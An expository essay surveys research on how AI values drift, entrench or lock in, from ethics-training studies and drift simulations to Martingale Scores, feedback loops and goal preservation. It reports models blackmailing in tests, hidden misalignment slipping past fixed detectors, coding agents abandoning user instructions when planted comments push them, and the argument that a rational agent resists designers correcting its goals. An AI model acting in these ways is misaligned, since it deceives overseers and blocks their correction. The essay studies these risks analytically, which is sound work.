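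Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas worked better, even though the situations were quite different from those in the test. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the research, reports that training on examples of good behaviour cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, while adding ethical reasoning to the same examples cut it to 3%. It also reports that three million tokens of advice about dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens of cases resembling the test.

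This suggests that a model applies a value more widely if it has also learned the reasons for it. Learning the reasons might also make the value easier to revise, since a model that has learned why blackmail is wrong can check an argument against those reasons. But the tests measured only whether the models behaved well, so a model that had merely become rigid about blackmail would have got the same score.

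Other attempts to shape a model's character may work less well, and change its behaviour only in situations like those in the training.

Values that don't generalize beyond training would be a particular problem in extended deliberation, which would raise questions that no trainer had thought of. For example, a model might learn to be kind in conversations about people and then spend a thousand years considering what it owes to software copies of itself. If its kindness doesn't extend to that question, something else will determine its answer. To an outside observer this would look like drift, even if none of its learned values had changed.

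### Drift through repeated modification

Developers could try to correct a model each time its values went wrong. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, consider whether this would work indefinitely. Their *Alignment Drift Hypothesis* is that an AI that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers select for good behaviour with fixed but unreliable tests. The modifications could be rounds of training or the gradual build-up of an agent's memories.

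One analogy compares an aligned model to a warm pot in a cold room. Only a few of a model's possible states are aligned, so random changes tend to make it less aligned, just as the pot tends to lose heat. Tests and corrections counteract this, like a burner under the pot. But if the tests stay the same, each round removes only the misalignment they can detect, so hidden misalignment builds up.

Clymer and colleagues also give a good objection to this argument. A misaligned model that passes every test is in a rare state too, so it isn't obvious why random changes should lead there. The hypothesis holds only if there are far more ways to be secretly misaligned than aligned, and if a model can drift from aligned to secretly misaligned without ever performing noticeably worse. They know of no tests of either claim.

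They simulated 10,000 AI agents to see how fast such drift might be. Each agent has its own chance of becoming misaligned at each step, and its misalignment is either detectable or not. Developers remove the misaligned agents they detect and replace them with aligned ones whose traits come from the current population. Alignment fell surprisingly slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps.

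This happens because agents that drift quickly get caught early. After a thousand steps, most agents that tend to drift within a thousand steps have already done so, and about one in a thousand of the rest will drift at the next step. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... is about 7.5 after a thousand steps and 14.4 after a million, so roughly twice as much damage accumulates over the first million steps as over the first thousand. The result depends on having some slow-drifting agents at the start. If they are rare, a lot of hidden misalignment can build up before they predominate.

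In a second simulation, ordinary training adjusts a single model to satisfy a misalignment detector. When the detector finds a problem, training can reduce the error by making the model more aligned or by making the detector less accurate, and in the simulation it does some of both. Clymer and colleagues compare this to hammering a nail into a box on a slippery floor, where each blow drives the nail in but also pushes the box further away. However, the model stays aligned if fooling the detector also makes the model worse at its other work.

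They also ran a small experiment with real models. They trained Llama-3-70B on ordinary instructions that neither rewarded nor punished alignment, and then gave it dilemmas in which it could break the law or mislead people to protect itself. Llama hardly drifted. GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned at first and then less so, which the hypothesis doesn't predict and the researchers couldn't explain. They concluded that the hypothesis is probably false for current AI agents but might hold for more capable ones.

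A reader of the post suggested that when further training damages a model's alignment, the model will probably return to roughly how it behaved before alignment training. This fits what Ji and colleagues found. It would also mean that the drift has an endpoint. That is better than unlimited drift if the pretrained behaviour is merely incoherent, but not if it includes blackmail.

### Agents that reconsider their goals

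A model's values could also change because it thinks about them. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) starts from a skill that long projects seem to require, which is knowing how much of a plan to change when a step fails. For example, a chemist wants to cure a disease, so she works on a particular protein, and for that she tests a particular compound. If the compound fails, she has to know whether to adjust the dose, try another compound or give up on the protein.

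Lucassen and colleagues call this *stepping back*. They suggest that an agent should step back whenever rethinking its plan from some level, with everything it now knows, would change what it does next. They worry that an agent that learns this skill thoroughly will also apply it to its highest goals, such as doing what its developers want. If it would reject such a goal on reflection, getting better at planning could suddenly make it misaligned.

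They looked for early signs of this in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. In one test, they made the models start solving equations with a method that couldn't work, then interrupted them at intervals to ask whether they should switch methods. GPT-4 became more likely to answer yes shortly before it switched, as an agent that stepped back at the right time would. GPT-3.5 showed no such increase.

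Another test used the card game Dominion. A model might prefer a Smithy card to a Market, a Market to a Village, and a Village to a Smithy. Someone could exploit these circular preferences by charging the model a little for each trade until it was back to the card it started with. GPT-4 had fewer circular preferences than GPT-3.5, and it chose to remove them every time the researchers pointed them out.

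Lucassen and colleagues interpret this as a warning, because a more capable model may be more willing to give up unstable preferences once it examines them. But preferences about cards are mostly beliefs about how to win, and a good reasoner should correct them when they conflict. A mind that never reexamined its values would have ossified. The danger is in how the model resolves the inconsistency. To break a circle of three preferences, it has to reverse at least one, and consistency alone doesn't determine which. If an accident of wording decides this, the model's values have drifted, even though each step seemed like reasoning. A model may also reason itself into a stronger version of the view it started with.

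### Low drift in a distorted society

Some proposals for extended deliberation use many simulated people rather than a single mind. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* found that few simulated people changed their values over repeated conversations, but the group's values still ended up badly distorted.

The researchers gave each simulated person the values of one of about 1,200 real people from the World Values Survey. The survey places people on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression values. Based on their assigned values, 10.3% of the group were both traditional and survival-oriented at the start. By the end, this share was 18.4% with GPT-4o, 37.2% with Gemini-2.5-Flash and 39.2% with Gemma-4-E4B. The share of people in the middle of both scales fell from 19.8% to 13.0%, 7.7% and 6.6%, respectively.

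Drift can't explain most of the growth in the traditional, survival-oriented group. With GPT-4o, that group grew by about eight percentage points, roughly four times the share of people who drifted even on the stricter measure. The main problem was that more than half of the simulated people failed to express their assigned values even in their first two conversations. GPT-4o was much more likely to fail this way when the researchers also told it to be persuasive. It did better without demographic details such as age and religion, and in a smaller test with 82 simulated people, the share who expressed their assigned values rose from 44% to 71%.

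This would be a serious problem for a scheme that relied on a simulated society to keep its members' values diverse. Measuring drift from the first conversation onwards would show almost everyone to be stable, even though many of the moderates had been missing from the start. Running more copies wouldn't help, because errors that lean the same way don't cancel out.

### Different values in the same model

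*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested how firmly AI coding agents hold particular values. The researchers gave each agent a standing instruction that favoured one value over another, followed by 12 programming requests. One instruction, for example, was to keep personal details in user records because they were useful for analysis. The researchers also planted code comments in favour of the other value, ranging from friendly tips from colleagues to warnings about legal penalties. They ran each test ten times.

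| The instruction favoured | The comments favoured | GPT-5 mini | Haiku 4.5 | Grok Code Fast 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | Privacy | Almost always disobeyed | Often disobeyed | Some violations, probably unintended |
| Privacy | Utility | Obeyed | Obeyed | Often disobeyed |
| Convenience | Security | Disobeyed more over time | Disobeyed more over time | Some violations, perhaps unintended |
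| Security | Convenience | Mostly obeyed | Mostly obeyed | Mostly obeyed |
| Efficiency | Security | Always disobeyed by the ninth request | Rarely disobeyed | Rarely disobeyed |
| Security | Efficiency | Mostly obeyed | Rarely disobeyed | Rarely disobeyed |

GPT-5 mini stopped following instructions that conflicted with privacy or security, but kept following those that agreed with these values. Without the comments, it hardly ever broke the instruction to favour utility over privacy. Saebo and colleagues call this goal drift because the agent moved away from the goal its user had set, though it was also returning to its trained values.

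An agent that stops copying personal data after reading a legal warning in a code comment may be responding to a good reason, and a human programmer might do the same. It's also easier to write a convincing warning for security than against it, which could explain part of the difference. But the agents couldn't tell whether the comments were genuine, so anyone who can edit the code could use a model's firmest values to make it ignore its instructions.

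The values that hold firm differ between models. Grok Code Fast 1 kept to security but gave up privacy under pressure, and told the user that it was exporting records without anonymizing them. Haiku 4.5 gave up utility and convenience but rarely gave up efficiency.

A single model can therefore hold some values rigidly and others loosely, and its average drift would describe neither group accurately. If this is also true of a mind that deliberates for centuries, its loose values will probably weaken a little each time they conflict with the firm ones. In the random-walk model, a small, consistent bias like this matters more than noise. The mind could end up far from where it began without ever changing the values that a tester was most likely to check.

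## When reasoning and conversation reinforce the starting view

Thinking longer can make a view firmer without making it better, though proposals for extended deliberation assume that a mind's views tend to improve with more thought. Someone who spends an evening going over a quarrel may come up with ten new reasons why they were right and none why they were wrong. If a long-lived reasoner works like this, ten thousand years of reflection will mostly produce a more elaborate defence of its starting views.

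This reinforcement is hard to detect in a single case, because someone who starts fairly confident and becomes more so may simply have been right. But probability theory provides a test for it over many cases.

### The martingale property

Suppose a juror thinks there is a 60% chance that the defendant is guilty. Tomorrow she will hear the result of a laboratory test that comes out positive for 80% of guilty people and 30% of innocent ones. She should therefore expect a positive result with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3, which is 60%. By Bayes' rule, a positive result would raise her belief in his guilt to 80% and a negative one would lower it to 30%. Her belief tomorrow will on average be

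0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%

which is what she believes now. This is the *martingale property*: the average of a rational reasoner's possible future beliefs equals its current belief. The juror can predict that her belief is more likely to rise than to fall, but the fall would be larger, so the two cancel out. If she expected her belief to rise on average, she would already have a reason to raise it today.

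He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a measure of belief entrenchment. They record a model's belief on many questions before and after a step of reasoning, and fit a straight line:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score, which should be zero for a rational reasoner. If M is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise compared with beliefs that start low. For example, if M is 0.1, two beliefs that start at 30% and 70% will on average be 44 points apart after the step instead of 40. If M is negative, beliefs tend to move closer together, which suggests the reasoner is overreacting to what it has just considered.

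### Entrenchment in six models

He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek R1, in three domains. The models forecast events, using questions from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket. They considered moral and political claims from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. They also decided whether a conference should accept a research paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model either reasoned step by step (*chain of thought*) or debated a copy of itself. The researchers told it to think critically, told it to argue only for what it already believed, or gave it no special instructions. Another model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assigned a probability after each step.

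With chain of thought, the score was positive in 51 of 54 settings, and significantly so in 48. All three exceptions were in paper review, with models told to argue only for their existing belief. This is odd, because those instructions should have produced the most entrenchment.

With chain of thought, the mean score for a single step of reasoning was 0.103 on the value-laden questions and 0.037 on forecasting. If nothing else intervened, the distance between two opinions would double in about seven steps on the value-laden questions and in about nineteen on forecasting. The distance couldn't keep doubling, because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 100%.

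Averaging the individual scores gives a mixed picture of debate:

| Domain | Mean score with chain of thought | Mean score with debate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Value-laden questions | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Paper review | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Using a regression, He and colleagues conclude that debate reduces entrenchment overall. This conclusion fits the first two rows but not the third. They also report a higher mean of 0.086 for chain of thought in paper review, which doesn't match their individual scores if the three negative scores are counted as negative.

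Asking models to think critically made very little difference. The mean score was 0.072 with those instructions, 0.075 with none, and 0.082 when models were told to defend their existing belief. He and colleagues suggest that training has already given models most of what critical-thinking instructions could provide. Telling a mind to keep questioning itself looks like a weak safeguard for a long deliberation.

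### What the score can miss

A positive score means that something is wrong, but the problem may not be in the reasoning. Suppose a model is underconfident at first, and 80% of the claims it calls 60% likely are true. A good reasoner would become more confident in those claims as it thought about them, so the score would be positive even though its beliefs were improving.

The forecasting results count against this innocent explanation. He and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened. It is zero for perfect forecasts and 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. When using chain of thought, models with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than 0.25, while those with a Martingale Score of about 0.04 did worse. However, they found no such link in paper review, and accuracy can't be checked on the r/ChangeMyView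 questions because they have no agreed answers. Whether entrenchment is harmful is therefore least clear in the domain where Martingale Scores were highest.

It is also unclear whose beliefs the score measures. The judging model is told to give its own opinion as an independent observer, starting before it reads any of the reasoning. When GPT-4o judges DeepSeek's reasoning, the score therefore reflects how far that reasoning moved GPT-4o from its own initial opinion. The score could be positive because DeepSeek argued one-sidedly or because GPT-4o is easily persuaded of what it already believes. He and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of three other models and two people, and found correlations between 0.72 and 0.88. This shows that different readers get similar impressions from the same arguments, but not that those impressions match what the reasoning model believes.

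Noise in the ratings has the opposite effect. If the judge rates a belief too high at one step, its next rating will probably be lower, and the belief will seem to have fallen when nothing changed. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a perfectly rational reasoner and added this kind of noise. The reasoner's score was −0.035 instead of zero, and a correction using the rating from one step earlier removed the error. He and colleagues did not make this correction, so their scores may understate how entrenched their models were. But their judge rated a whole chain of reasoning at once, so its mistakes may have carried over from step to step, which would make this bias smaller.

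The Martingale Score has a more basic limitation as a measure of ossification, because it detects biased movement and an ossified mind may not move at all. In Pólya's urn with seven red balls out of ten, the next draw has a 70% chance of raising the share of red to 8/11, or 72.7%, and a 30% chance of lowering it to 7/11, or 63.6%. The expected share is still exactly 70%. A reasoner whose confidence behaved like the share of red balls would therefore have a perfect score of zero, even though early luck had largely fixed its view. A mind that never changed any of its beliefs would also score zero.

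In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that resembles the urn. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with all its earlier answers in view. The average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled, as the martingale property requires. Kim and colleagues see this as a move towards coherence and report that the settled probabilities were better calibrated. But the model received no new information about the question, only its own previous answers. If a long-lived reasoner's views settled in the same way, their stability would not be evidence that they were true.

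### Tests of newer models

The six models were all available by mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six trained specifically to reason at length, was clearly the least entrenched, which is a hint that newer models might do better.

Akke and colleagues applied their corrected score to five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose batches of biology and chemistry experiments, for example by picking which ligand and solvent to combine, and got results after each batch. They overreacted to the results instead of sticking to their initial beliefs, and the first batch moved their beliefs about three times as far as later batches did.

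This is compatible with the earlier finding because the models that He and colleagues tested were mostly working through information they already had, while the newer ones kept getting new data. The same model might become entrenched when it thinks alone and overreact when new evidence arrives. Extended deliberation about values would probably be more like the first situation, since the reasoner would mostly be responding to its own earlier thoughts.

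A reasoner could respond to every result it sees and still fail to look for fresh evidence. The models in Akke and colleagues' study mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning, yet they kept choosing experiments close to those they had already tried. They explored more when the list of past experiments was hidden but a statistical tool that had learned from those experiments remained available.

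Other tests look for confirmation bias more directly, with mixed results. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) asked models to discover a hidden rule by proposing examples, and counted how often they tried examples that their current guess ruled out. Recent models with longer reasoning tried such examples more often. *DERELAB* (2026) gave models evidence against a conclusion and found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task, although turning on extended thinking suppressed it in Qwen3-32B. GPT-5-mini recognised 95% of the time that the evidence weakened the conclusion, but gave the right answer about the conclusion itself only 20% of the time.

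More thinking doesn't always help. According to *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026), when a model's immediate answer is wrong, a full chain of thought often arrives at the same wrong answer. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models for six human biases and found that none became reliably less biased as it reasoned more. However, the models did little reasoning. GPT-5.1 used about 118 tokens at every setting above zero, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 620 even when allowed 8,192. On confirmation bias, the models tended to lean away from the view they were supposed to favour, which is the opposite of the human bias.

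Only anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate, clearly matched the human pattern of bias. Telling models to restate every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring on all five test items, but extra reasoning did not. Five items are too few to be sure, but an instruction aimed at a specific error may work better than general advice to be critical.

In a long deliberation, it matters most whether the reasoner stays open to new evidence. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared the belief updates of Llama 3.1 70B with ideal Bayesian ones over many rounds of a game. The updates started out about the right size and later became too small. The Bayesian standard already gives new evidence less weight as the rounds go by, so the model was becoming less responsive than it should have been. However, Llama 3.1 70B is an old model, and the game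 was about predicting an opponent rather than deciding what matters.

Reasoning can also weaken a model's adherence to its stated values. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, asked four models which of ten basic values they would encourage in someone facing a dilemma, then looked for those values in the models' advice. On a scale where random labels would score about 0.30 and perfect agreement 1, GPT-4o's advice matched its stated values at 0.45 without reasoning and 0.42 with it. Two small open models also got worse, while Gemini 3 Flash improved slightly, from 0.48 to 0.50. Some of the mismatch may be reasonable, because thinking about a dilemma can reveal that a value matters less there than it first seemed.

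### Loops between people and AI

Talking to others can help a mind that keeps persuading itself, but only if they have something independent to contribute. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that people and language models may be repeating each other's opinions and treating the agreement as independent support. Developers train models on what people write and prefer, people learn from the models, and developers then train new models on what those people write.

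In one mathematical model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Everyone keeps making noisy observations of it. The people tell the AI their overall opinions, and the AI combines these and reports the result back. The AI's opinion already contains theirs, but nobody corrects for this, so they count the same evidence repeatedly.

Whether this leads to lock-in depends on how strongly an opinion comes back after one trip from the people to the AI and back again. With N − 1 people, the factor is

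(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

where λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's opinion and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. If the factor is 0.9, the echoes of each observation fade, and later observations eventually correct early mistakes. If it is 1.1, every echo is louder than the last. After fifty round trips, the echo of the first observation carries about 117 times its original weight, and new evidence can't catch up. Qiu and colleagues prove that above a factor of 1, the group is certain to miss the truth, and in their simulations it became confident of a false answer.

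With a hundred people, λ₁ and λ₂ need only be slightly above 0.1, so fairly modest trust seems enough. But this depends on the AI treating a hundred opinions as a hundred separate pieces of evidence. If it treated their average as a single opinion, λ₁ would be 1/100 and the factor would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI's reports more than their own. Qiu and colleagues also note that people give less weight to each person's opinion in a larger group, and that fact-checking and AI knowledge from sources other than users would work against lock-in.

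They tested whether something similar happens in ordinary language by having GPT-4.1-Nano play 100 people with opinions taken from r/ChangeMyView. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had summarised all their opinions. On all four topics, the group converged on an extreme position, at around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one case, opinions that had been balanced around the middle ended up near 0.9, whereas simple averaging would have left them in the middle. The feedback loop may have caused this shift, but since one model played every part, that model's own leanings could also have caused it. The simulations also introduced no new evidence, so they can't show whether a group that had converged in this way would ignore it.

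### Evidence from real chatbot use

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, using about 838,000 conversations from 167,000 people over a year. They extracted the concepts people mentioned, picked out the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied these were. Over the year, the variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo.

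Their main evidence comes from the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. If new versions feed people's own opinions back to them, the trend in variety should turn downwards at those dates. On the main measure, it did so at all three switches they could study. They then followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for who they were, the date and other differences. The estimated effect of new versions was negative on all six measures of variety, but statistically significant on only two.

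This is weak evidence for a loop. There are only three dates, and anything else that changed around the same time, such as students leaving the site at the end of term, could have altered the trend. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of analysis is vulnerable to such coincidences, and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

Even if new versions did cause them, the loop might not be the reason, because a new version differs from the old one in many ways. If it were better at programming or more reluctant to discuss religion, people might bring it a narrower range of questions, even if its developers had never trained it on users' opinions. To isolate the loop, researchers would need to compare versions that differed only in whether their training data included opinions that earlier versions had influenced. Qiu and colleagues suggest randomised experiments, which AI companies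 are best placed to run.

The variety of concepts is also an indirect measure of the variety of values. People on opposite sides of the abortion debate mention many of the same concepts, and people who agree about everything may discuss different subjects. The range of moral topics people discuss could therefore shrink while they disagree as much as ever.

An AI might also narrow people's thinking simply by suggesting a limited range of options. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 research ideas using AI agents told to be original. The ideas were about 7.5% less spread out than human papers in the same areas, and they stayed closer to the papers the agents started from than later human work did. If scientists adopted these ideas and the next agents started from the resulting papers, the range might shrink further, but Tang and Yang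 didn't test that. They also studied research topics rather than moral positions.

### Personal assistants and changing norms

The lock-in hypothesis concerns a whole population that shares one AI. A personal assistant could instead reinforce the values each user held in the past. For example, if an assistant has learned from ten years of a woman's messages that she puts her career first, it might keep recommending jobs in distant cities after she has begun to care more about her ageing parents.

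Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study this with a model in which values are points in space. One point is the user's values, another is her assistant's picture of them, and a third is the set of values that would suit her society's current circumstances. This third point moves as circumstances change. At each step:

- the user moves a share w of the way towards the values that suit her circumstances;
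- the assistant's influence pulls her a share α of the way towards its picture of her;
- the assistant moves its picture a share λ of the way towards her current values.

If circumstances change at a steady speed, the user ends up a fixed distance behind them. Dividing that distance by the speed gives her delay in steps:

delay = (1/w) × (1 + α/λ)

With w at 0.05, a user without an assistant is 20 steps behind. With an assistant at the default settings, where α and λ are both 0.1, she is 40 steps behind. The damage depends on how the assistant's influence compares with how fast it learns, so even a very influential assistant does little harm if it quickly notices that its user has changed.

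As long as the assistant keeps learning, the user's values lag behind circumstances but change just as fast, so they aren't locked in. If the assistant never updates its picture, she keeps falling further behind. With α at 0.1, her values then move at only a third of the speed they should.

The problem gets worse if people's values also affect the norms around them, as voters' values affect laws. Tomašev and colleagues add a pull on social norms towards the population's average values. People who are behind then slow the norms too, an effect the researchers call double stagnation. The last column of the table assumes a pull of 5% per step and shows the speed of the norms as a percentage of the speed that outside forces alone would produce.

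| Assistant's influence (α) | Assistant's learning rate (λ) | User's delay | Speed of norms that respond to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Irrelevant | 20 steps | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 steps | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 steps | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1,020 steps | 2% |
| 0.5 | Never updates | Keeps growing | Eventually 0% |

In this model, norms freeze completely only if assistants never update and the norms depend on what people value. Slow updating can have nearly the same effect, though, because norms moving at 2% of their normal speed would look frozen to anyone living under them.

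Tomašev and colleagues also simulate a sudden change in circumstances. Users with a weakly influential assistant (α = 0.1) soon adapted, but those with a strongly influential one (α = 0.5) were still far from adapted when the simulation ended 120 steps later. Based on the model's equations, they were probably just adapting slowly, although Tomašev and colleagues describe them as trapped. With the default settings, the remaining gap shrinks by about 63% every 130 steps or so, compared with every 46 steps for the weaker influence.

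Throughout this period, people kept relying on their assistants. In the model, users trust an assistant more when its values match their own, so if both are out of date in the same way, nothing seems wrong. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and show that flattery makes it harder to escape by hiding any mismatch. Entrenched reasoning has a similar problem, because a mind that checks its conclusions only against its earlier ones will keep finding that they agree.

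Tomašev and colleagues prove that, under steady change, any increase in an assistant's influence makes the user worse off. This follows largely from how they define the assistant, which has information only about what its user used to value and so can only hold her back. A real assistant might help her adapt faster by telling her about new circumstances or arguments she hadn't considered. The model also keeps the population fixed, whereas a real society gains young people whose assistants have no old values to preserve.

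The proposed remedy is an assistant that reduces its influence and learns faster when its user's values no longer suit her circumstances. This works well in simulations, but the assistant has to know which values would suit her circumstances, and that is what people in a long deliberation about values are trying to work out. The model also rests on the assumption that society always changes for the better. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that people's older values can protect them from a harmful shift, such as the erosion of human rights. If a society began to persecute a minority, an assistant that treated the new norms as correct would weaken its user's commitment to her old values when she most needed them.

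## Fixing values on purpose

A woman whose society turned against a minority might wish that nothing could ever weaken her old commitments. If she could edit her own mind, she could make those commitments permanent in advance. Her values would then be fixed by choice rather than by early luck or misread evidence. A well-known argument implies that almost any rational agent would make the same choice.

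### Why an agent would refuse a new goal

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls this "goal-content integrity". An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent their replacement. The argument covers only final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. An agent will drop a subgoal when it finds a better means to the same end.

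Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a robot that wants only to win games of chess. Someone offers to make it value checkers as well. Suppose the robot has time for 1,000 games a year and wins 60% of its chess games. With both goals, it would divide its time equally and win 300 games of chess and 450 of checkers. It would then have 750 wins a year that it cared about, instead of 600. But the robot has to decide by its present values, which count only the chess wins, so it compares 600 wins with 300 and refuses.

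The robot would also ignore an argument that checkers is the better game, unless playing checkers improved its chess. It would accept the change if its owner were otherwise certain to unplug it, because 300 wins are better than none. Bostrom lists other exceptions. An agent might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it. It might change its goals because it already has a final goal about them, such as becoming compassionate. It might also delete a part of its goals that is unlikely ever to be worth the resources needed to store it.

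Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved that the argument depends on how an agent evaluates the future. The agent has to foresee how a change of goal would affect its later actions, and it has to judge the results by its current goals. The chess robot's choice comes out differently if either condition fails:

| How the robot evaluates the offer | Score if it refuses | Score if it accepts | Result |
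|---|---|---|---|
| Foresees the effects and uses its present values | 600 | 300 | Refuses |
| Foresees the effects but uses the values it would have afterwards | 600 | 750 | Accepts |
| Uses its present values but expects to play as before | 600 | 600 | Doesn't care |

The robot in the second row could do even better by rewriting its utility function to give every outcome the highest score. It would then have no reason to play anything. The robot in the last row might change its goals by accident.

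Only the robot in the top row is safe from these mistakes, but as Everitt and colleagues point out, the same stability will make it resist its designers if they gave it the wrong goal and try to correct it. If they built it to learn what to value by gradually changing its utility function, it will want to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. This would ruin an extended deliberation about values, because a mind that began with rough, provisional values could use them to decide to stop deliberating. It would lack this motive if its fixed goal were to find out what is right and do it, since new conclusions would then change its beliefs but not its goal.

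Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints all day without pressing it. The next day she doesn't paint, because she no longer wants a blue wall. On their view, she has never failed to take the means to a goal she had at the time.

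A critic in an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replied that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and has to press the button to get one. This seems right if wanting a blue wall means caring how the wall ends up, and not just being inclined to paint until the inclination passes. Southan agreed in the discussion that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and that AI systems might preserve their goals for other reasons. The paper therefore weakens the claim that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals more than it weakens the prediction that powerful agents will do so. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, rejects most of Bostrom's list of aims that nearly all agents would share, but still finds a bias towards preserving one's desires.

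### People who can edit their values

People can't yet protect their values as the chess robot does, because they can't inspect or rewrite them. Stuart Armstrong predicted in 2018 that people would fix their values in place once they could. He thought an old person whose values hadn't changed since age eighteen was probably to be pitied, and one whose values hadn't changed since age five was a serious worry. But he expected AI systems to become good at manipulating people's values, perhaps on behalf of other people, and fixed values would protect against this. Longer lives would strengthen the case for fixing values, since values that drift for long enough may fall into an attractor.

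Armstrong expected that being able to fix values would change the whole course of human life. Many children would object to letting adolescence alter their values, and some might never go through it. Parents could fix their children's values permanently. People who knew they could never persuade one another about morality would have no reason to preach or to shame anyone, so they might get on better. But harmful values could last forever, and humanity could split into factions with nothing in common, unless strict rules governed the creation of new minds. Armstrong thought the divisions might matter less than they seem, because people with different values can still make bargains and because many moral disagreements are really about facts or loyalty to a group.

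The defence's weakness is that it protects whatever values a person has when she uses it, including any that manipulators have already instilled. One reader asked at what age people should settle down like sea squirts, whose larvae attach themselves permanently to a rock and then, as Bostrom mentions in a footnote, digest part of their own brains.

Another reader argued that even people who like the idea of their values evolving naturally should usually prevent it, because a future in which they want something else will tend to be worse by their present values. On this view, they should accept that loss only if they care more about the change itself. Armstrong answered that many people seem to value some drift. Bostrom's example is someone who doesn't much like children but decides to have one, expecting to love it. She may want to become a person who loves a child for its own sake, or she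 may want a life as a parent, which brings the new values with it. Either way, her present values favour the change, so she is not making a mistake that the chess robot would avoid. Armstrong wanted to leave some room for moral progress, within limits.

### Parfit's Russian

Someone who expects his values to change for the worse can try to bind himself without editing his mind. Derek Parfit described such a man in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016) retells the case. A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit a great deal of land, which he wants to give to the peasants. He fears his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind, and to regard the man who asks her as "his corrupted later self".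 Years later he inherits the land, no longer believes in giving it away, and tells her he releases her from the promise. She thinks nobody can release her, because the man she made the promise to no longer exists.

Her reasoning depends on treating an earlier and a later self somewhat like different people. Parfit (1973) had already argued that this view can be partly true. He distinguished *connectedness*, direct links such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention, from *continuity*, which needs only an unbroken chain of such links. A man of eighty may remember nothing of a day when he was ten, but if he remembered each day on the next, he still has continuity of memory with the boy he was. Connectedness comes in degrees, and Parfit thought that as it weakens, past commitments bind a person less.

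In a very long life, a mind could lose almost all of its direct links to its starting self. If it lost half of its remaining links every ten years, about a thousandth would be left after a century and practically none after a thousand years, though continuity would still be unbroken.

The wife's reasoning also counts against the younger man. If the older Russian is a different person, he can't cancel a promise made to the younger one, but the younger man has also given away another person's land. The less the two have in common, the weaker the younger man's claim to decide for the older. The book chapter *How should we treat our future selves?* argues that a person's future self has a right to an "open present", the freedom to act on her own principles, and that the present self has a duty to protect her capacity to do so. The young Russian leaves his older self alive and free in most ways,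 but takes away the choice that matters most to both of them.

It also matters why his ideals faded. If he simply came to enjoy the prospect of being rich, his values drifted, and his wife is right to be suspicious of him. But suppose he had learned that the peasants would lose the land to moneylenders within a year and end up poorer. He would then have a good reason to revoke the document, one his younger self would have accepted. His wife's promise has no exception for this case. Earlier values deserve some authority when a person formed them in circumstances that protected them better from temptation. They aren't right just because they came first, and the young man knew less than his older self.

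### Keeping an institution's values for millions of years

An institution staffed by AI systems could preserve its values more reliably than the Russian, who depends on one woman's memory and resolve. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, describes how such an institution might do so for millions of years.

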